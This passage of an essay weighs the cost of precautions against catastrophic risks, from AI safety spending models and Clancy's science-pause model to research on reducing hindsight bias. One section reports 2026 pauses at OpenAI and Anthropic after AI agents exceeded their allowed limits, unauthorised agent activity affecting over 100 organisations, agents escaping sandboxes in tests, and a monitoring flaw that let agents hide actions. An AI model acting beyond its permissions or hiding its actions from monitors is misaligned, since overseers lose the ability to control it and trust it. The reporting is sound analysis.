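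Heavy spending on AI safety could still be justified. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the recommended spending in the corrected model would be about 8.3% of output a year. But the result depends just as much on how well the spending works. If it were a tenth as effective, even Jones's uncorrected test would fall to 0.3.

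No one has measured how much such spending would reduce the risk, and the guesses differ widely. On Jones's main assumptions, the first $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion, spread over three kinds of danger, would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, over 20 times as much.

Jones's recommendation covers only one danger. If ten dangers each justified spending 8.1% of output, the total would be 81%, which is the difficulty Martin and Pindyck described.

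### What a year's delay costs

A government can also reduce some risks by slowing a technology's development. Shulman and Thornley mention paying researchers large salaries to do something else, but leave this out of their $400 billion figure because they think it would burden people too heavily. They note that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new goods and cures for diseases.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) estimates the cost of delaying a danger by pausing science. Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, supposes that science will soon let small groups make viruses deadlier than any in nature. He compares a world where science continues as usual with one where all science stops for a year, which would postpone this danger by a year.

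Losing a year of science would lower both future incomes and life expectancy. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year, once the discoveries have had time to spread. That adds about 0.125% to a person's lifetime welfare. World life expectancy has also been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with 56% of the increase. That share adds another 0.261% to lifetime welfare.

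To show how these compare with the danger, he imagines a parent who could order the pause. The child and the grandchild would each be spared one year of the extra danger, but the grandchild would lose the benefits of a year of science. (The child would lose nothing, because the benefits arrive so slowly.) If d is the extra yearly chance of dying, U is the welfare of a whole life, and x and y are the two gains from science, the parent should be indifferent when

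2dU = (x + y)U,

which makes d about 0.19%. Clancy's preferred version of the full model gives 0.12%. The forecasts he considers best imply an extra risk of only 0.002% to 0.04% a year, so on these figures the pause would cost at least three times what it saved.

A loss of 0.25% of American output is about $78 billion a year. Within about five years after the losses began, the pause would have cost the country as much as Shulman and Thornley's entire programme, not counting the lost health.

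If officials could stop only the dangerous research, instead of all science, and keep nine-tenths of the benefits, the break-even risk in the parent's example would fall to about 0.02% a year, which is within the range of the forecasts. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. If he was right, such a selective pause isn't possible. If research continued elsewhere and a general pause delayed the danger by only five weeks instead of a year, the break-even risk would be about 2% a year.

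Clancy's answer changes if the new viruses could end civilisation. His forecasts come from a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, debated the risks. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, speeding up science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so neither group's forecasts are conclusive.

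This table shows where each work gets the three quantities.

| Work | Value of the reduction in risk | Cost of the precaution | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Calculated in years of life | Scaled up from a World Bank estimate | Assumed |
| Shulman and Thornley | Calculated | Added up from budgets, a proposal and guesses | Assumed |
| Growiec and Prettner | Calculated | Not estimated | Assumed to be all of it |
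| Jones | Calculated | Not estimated for any programme | Assumed |
| Clancy | Calculated from forecasts of the danger | Calculated from past gains in income and health | Assumed to be one year of the danger |

### The pauses at AI companies in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two AI companies delayed some of their own work after AI agents went beyond the limits set by the companies' tests or training.

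OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

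In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1. The Press Trust of India dated the incident behind the pause to September 20, so the pause probably lasted no more than 11 days. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

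Neither company seems to have published what any of this cost. A full account would include idle staff and computers, delayed revenue, and whatever customers would have gained from having better models sooner, minus what the companies gained from the time. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws the company hadn't known about. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, so some of the benefit went to people outside the company.

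Responding to one incident took 11 days of training time, and a rule of stopping after every incident that looked as serious could take far more. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If these were 100 separate incidents and the company had stopped for 11 days after each, one after another, it would have lost three years of training. That estimate is surely too high, because many of the incidents may have been minor and one repair can fix the fault behind several of them.

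It is also unclear how much risk the pauses removed. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

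## How can the cost of prevention be judged without hindsight?

Someone who knows how a disaster ended can try to set that knowledge aside or consult records from before it happened. Psychologists have mostly tested ways of setting the knowledge aside, and most of these have failed.

### Warnings, rewards and effort

The obvious remedy is to tell people about hindsight bias. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tried this with 109 volunteers in Oregon. He gave them 27 two-choice general-knowledge questions with the correct answers circled, and asked them to respond as they would have without seeing those answers. He urged one group to concentrate as hard as they could. He described the bias to another group, showed them an example, and advised them to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right.

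| Group | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the answers (from an earlier experiment) | 52.6% |
| Saw the answers | 62.2% |
| Saw the answers and an appeal to try hard | 61.8% |
| Saw the answers and a warning about the bias | 63.1% |

Neither the appeal nor the warning made any real difference. The volunteers had chosen which session to attend, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but later studies mostly agree. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a master's thesis that reviews the remedies, reports that the bias wasn't reduced by cash rewards, feedback on earlier mistakes, group discussion, or telling people that they would have to answer for their performance. Gordon argues that the bias comes from how people absorb information, so trying harder doesn't help. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff still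 holds that warnings have no discernible effect.

Weber, Albrecht and colleagues report an exception in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (2025). In their study, 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders read about a young man leaving prison after serving a sentence for murdering his mother. The description made him seem fairly low-risk. Everyone rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release, from 0 to 100.

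| What participants read | Students' average rating | Professionals' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 57 | 45 |
| The case, and that he later committed a violent offence | 78 | 50 |
| The same, with an instruction to disregard the offence because nobody could have known of it | 64 | 45 |

The plain instruction removed most of the students' bias. But the students who read about the offence without the instruction may have thought they were supposed to take the offence into account, since it is evidence of how dangerous the man was. The instruction could therefore have cleared up a misunderstanding about the task. Fischhoff's students in 1975 showed nearly the full bias even when he asked them to ignore the ending.

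The professionals showed no significant bias, but the groups were small. The true gap between the first two groups of professionals could be anywhere from about −11 to 22 points, based on the published averages and spreads, which includes the students' gap of 21. Weber and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

### Writing down other outcomes

More experiments support having people give reasons why things could have gone differently. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias in their 1977 study by making people consider how a scientific experiment could have turned out otherwise. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tested 194 neuropsychologists. Some read a patient's history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses, while others were first told that a particular one was correct. Gordon writes that listing reasons reduced the bias in this and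 similar studies, rather than eliminating it, as the title suggests. Roese and Vohs also recommend looking for other causal explanations.

People apparently have to write the reasons down. The judge in the drawbridge experiment only asked jurors to think about other outcomes, and Fischhoff only advised his volunteers to do so.

Asking people for too many reasons why an event could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave 79 students a version of Fischhoff's story about the Gurkha war. Students who didn't know the winner gave each side an average chance of 48%. Those who knew the winner thought they would have given that side 58%. That figure fell to 54% among students who also had to list two ways the other side could have won, but rose to 68% among those who had to list ten.

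The students asked for ten alternatives found the task hard. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation with experiments on a football game and the 2000 American presidential election. Listing 12 alternatives increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

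The fall from 58% to 54% when students listed two reasons was not statistically significant, with about 20 students in each group, so the study is better evidence that long lists do harm than that short ones help.

Professional judges may need a different exercise. In a 1997 study that Gordon describes, judges assessed an auditor who had failed to foresee a company's troubles. Listing other outcomes didn't help them, but the outcome no longer affected their verdicts when they listed everyone the auditor would have harmed by making the opposite assessment and being wrong. The researchers didn't ask the judges to estimate probabilities, so the judges may still have thought the troubles were foreseeable.

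That exercise is useful for judging prevention because it draws attention to the people harmed by false alarms. Someone criticising the railway could list who would have suffered if it had closed a sound bridge for repairs, such as commuters and businesses that relied on its freight.

None of these experiments covered the other warnings that people forget to count. A critic could try to list those warnings from memory, but it is safer to look in the files. The results with long lists suggest that someone who struggles to name ten other problems that worried NASA in 1986 may conclude that it had few.

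### Recorded forecasts

Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson called writing down forecasts in advance "the obvious solution". A useful record gives the event, the deadline, the probability and the main reasons, and nobody should be able to change it later. To help judge prevention, it should also list the precautions people considered and their prices.

Memory is an unreliable record of earlier estimates, even over a short time. In another of the 1976 experiments, Fischhoff asked volunteers to assign probabilities to the answers to general-knowledge questions and, about an hour later, to recall those probabilities. Those who had not seen the correct answers recalled 66% of their responses accurately, compared with 53% for those who had. In 72% of the second group's errors, people remembered giving the correct answer a higher probability than they had.

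Written notes seem to reduce hindsight bias. Gordon cites two studies in which people who got back the notes they had made while predicting recalled their predictions with less bias. The notes may only have jogged their memories, so it is uncertain whether reading someone else's notes would make a critic fairer.

Probability forecasts can be tested as a set, even though one outcome can't show whether one probability was right. Suppose the railway's inspectors had given each of the 400 cracks a 0.25% chance of bringing down its bridge that year. They would have expected one collapse, so one collapse would not be a sign of a mistake. Five collapses would be a sign that the forecasts were too low, because the chance of five or more would be less than 0.4% if the forecasts were right and the bridges independent.

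Forecasts cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask. A railway that recorded forecasts about cracks might have none about floods washing away its embankments.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A team can find questions it has missed by imagining that its plan has already failed and explaining why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this exercise as the "premortem". Before the team commits to a plan, each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the imagined failure. The team then combines the lists, picks the most serious reasons and changes the plan to address them.

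It could also be used to estimate cost. If the team writes a precaution and its price beside each reason, the total for all the reasons that look equally serious is a rough estimate of the cost of a general policy of guarding against them. The team would make this estimate before anyone knew which reason mattered, so they couldn't use hindsight to leave out the others.

A long list of possible failures could reassure a team simply because it was hard to write, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, students listed either 3 or 12 thoughts about succeeding or failing on a real exam, before taking it or just after learning their grades. Listing 12 thoughts about failing affected their judgments in the same way as listing 3 thoughts about succeeding.

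Asking each member for only two or three reasons might avoid this. Ten people could still produce 20 or 30 reasons without anyone finding it difficult. That is a guess based on the student experiments, which didn't involve teams or plans.

### Comparing a plan with finished projects

Imagining failures says little about what the precautions will really cost. For that, planners can use reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on how similar projects turned out. Gordon sets out the procedure that Kahneman and Tversky proposed:

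1. Choose a class of comparable past cases.
2. Find the average result and how widely the results varied.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case.
4. Use past experience to judge how well such intuitions predict results.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the average, going further the less reliable the intuitions are.

If m is the average for the class, x is the intuitive estimate and w is the weight that intuition deserves, from 0 to 1, the adjusted estimate is

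m + w(x − m).

Suppose the railway's past bridge repairs cost an average of $130,000, and its engineer expects the new ones to cost $90,000 each. If such estimates should get a weight of 0.4 and the past average a weight of 0.6, the adjusted estimate is $114,000 per bridge. For 400 bridges, that raises the forecast from $36 million to $45.6 million.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues instead raise a new estimate in line with the overruns on similar projects, as his consultancy did for the Swiss repository. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that Britain and Denmark have made this method, called reference class forecasting, mandatory for public investments. They cite eight evaluations by other researchers as confirming its value and accuracy. Flyvbjerg helped to develop the method, so those evaluations should count for more than his own endorsement. The method has a better practical record than the others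 here, but it corrects only the estimated price of a precaution and not the number of precautions needed.

Flyvbjerg and Bester also want governments to reward accurate forecasters and punish inaccurate ones, with independent audits to check the results. Rewards failed against hindsight bias, but they may work here because some planners understate costs on purpose. But punishing a forecaster after one bad result risks outcome bias. If a forecaster correctly gives each project a 20% chance of a large overrun, about a fifth of the projects should still have one. Judging the whole set of forecasts would be fairer.

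Gordon suggests using reference classes after a disaster too, by showing investigators how similar cases turned out before they decide how predictable the disaster was. The idea is plausible but untested, and an investigator who knows the outcome may choose a class that makes that outcome look inevitable. Even so, the method might counteract the hindsight bias that long inquiries can encourage. In a 1981 study by Pennington, a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one, perhaps because it gave people more details to fit to the outcome.

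### Reviewing a disaster without knowing the outcome

Investigators who don't know the outcome can't be biased by it. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors would decide the question of negligence before learning the outcome. They thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but saw enormous practical difficulties. Even if jurors aren't told the outcome, they can guess that somebody got hurt because they are hearing a negligence case.

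Cases are easier to disguise outside court. Gordon describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence officers based on the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973. Trainees estimate the chance of war from reports much like those available before the attack, altered just enough to hide their origin. Year after year they fail to predict the war, although it is a famous intelligence failure that officers study. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in Israeli intelligence, and gives no figures. If the account is right, it suggests that the attack was much less foreseeable than most Israelis believe, but it doesn't show that calling up some reserves as a precaution would have been too expensive.

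A blind review could also test whether the fatal warning stood out. The railway could draw 19 of the other 399 inspection sheets at random, add the one for the bridge that fell, and remove every name and later note. Engineers from elsewhere would then rank the 20 sheets by urgency. If most ranked the sheet for the fallen bridge first, the critics would have a strong case.

Suppose instead that they typically put it seventh. They judged six of the other 19 cracks to be worse, which suggests that they would have judged about 126 of the other 399 to be worse. The railway would have had to repair about 127 bridges, for $12.7 million, to reach the fatal one. That is 127 times the cost of the single fix, but less than a third of the $40 million for repairing all 400, and less than the $20 million loss. A sample of 19 gives only a rough figure, and the method fails when reviewers recognise a famous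 disaster, as most rocket engineers would if they were given a disguised memo about O-rings.

Rules written beforehand offer some of the same protection. An investigator can check whether the railway followed its own standard for closing cracked bridges without guessing how likely the collapse had seemed. Gordon describes a 2011 study of judges who decided whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Knowing what the search had found affected the judges' estimates of its chance of success, but not their rulings. They may have relied on rules of thumb from approving warrants, which they do before any search. But a rule can be too lax, and checking only whether people followed it won't reveal that.

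### A log of every warning

A railway doesn't have to reconstruct its other warnings if it recorded them as they arrived. This invented log covers one year. Staff graded each warning from 1 to 5 on the day it arrived, acted on those graded 4 or 5, and obtained a price for acting on the rest. The costs include lost traffic.

| Warning | Grade | Action | Cost or quoted price | What staff learned later |
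|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked beam, bridge 12 | 5 | Replaced | $120,000 | Beam broke under a normal load in a test |
| Loose rock above a tunnel | 4 | Fitted a net | $60,000 | No rock fell |
| Faulty signal | 4 | Replaced | $30,000 | Signal was sound |
| Worn track at a junction | 4 | Replaced | $50,000 | Track was sound |
| Rust on bridge 7 | 3 | None | $90,000 | No harm |
| Water under an embankment | 3 | None | $80,000 | Embankment collapsed, with a loss of $900,000 |
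| Cracked beam, bridge 20 | 3 | None | $110,000 | No harm |
| Tree leaning over the line | 2 | None | $2,000 | No harm |

Without foreknowledge of the collapse, the railway would have had to act on all seven warnings in the log graded 3 or higher, which would have cost $540,000. Two of the seven were real dangers and five were false alarms, so this policy would have cost $270,000 for each disaster prevented. After the collapse, a reporter could write that the railway lost $900,000 to save $80,000, but that comparison relies on hindsight.

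The railway had already spent $260,000 on the four higher-graded warnings. Acting on the three warnings graded 3 would have cost another $280,000, 3.5 times the cost of the single fix, and would have prevented a $900,000 loss. On this evidence, the railway should lower its threshold.

But someone who examines only the year of the disaster will overestimate the base rate. Suppose the logs for the previous nine years contain 27 more warnings graded 3, which would have cost the same on average to act on, and the railway ignored them all without harm. Over the whole decade, acting on every such warning would have cost $2.8 million to prevent one $900,000 collapse, so the railway's threshold looks sensible.

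Even ten years of records aren't enough to tell whether the precautions are worth buying. They are if the true base rate is above about 10%, but with one disaster in 30 warnings, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Several railways could get a better estimate by pooling their logs, provided they used the same grades.

The last column is hard to fill in when the railway acted on the warning. Engineers can test a discarded beam by loading it until it breaks, but they can't judge a net by one year without rockfall, because it may still catch a rock in its tenth year. The railway should mark cases like the net as unresolved instead of counting them as false alarms.

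Staff also have to be willing to write warnings down. Citizens in Viscusi's experiments penalised companies for weighing costs, and a railway that expects jurors to do the same may record fewer warnings or grade them all as minor. Some false alarms would then be missing from the log, which would make prevention look cheaper than it was.

### Risks with no past cases

Listing alternatives and reviewing cases blind do not directly help with a catastrophe that has never happened, but they can help people draw better lessons from smaller accidents, such as a laboratory leak that infected nobody.

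Reference class forecasting can estimate what many precautions will cost, but not how likely the disaster is. A government planning a vaccine factory or an emergency shelter can look at what similar buildings cost, even if the plague it is preparing for is unlike any in history. Gordon notes that some events have no meaningful reference class and gives the Gurkha war as an example, though human extinction is a clearer one.

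Teams can imagine failures without any past cases, but this is difficult with an unfamiliar technology. The experiments on long lists suggest that people may take that difficulty as a sign that the technology is safe. Imagining failures also doesn't show how likely they are.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction, but if it happened, nobody would be left to score their forecasts. They can be scored on nearer events, such as whether a laboratory will have a serious accident within two years, though it is uncertain how far skill at such questions carries over to extinction. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament that Clancy used disagreed widely about extinction, and no result has yet shown which group was closer.

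An organisation can still log every warning about a new technology and add up what it spent on them, including delays, to learn the cost of its general policy. But it can't learn much from the log about how many catastrophes the policy prevented. If n similar warnings pass without a disaster and without anyone acting on them, the chance of disaster per warning is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). The earlier example of 50 speculative dangers had a threshold of one in four million. To show that a danger fell below it, the log would need about 12 million warnings that people had ignored without harm.
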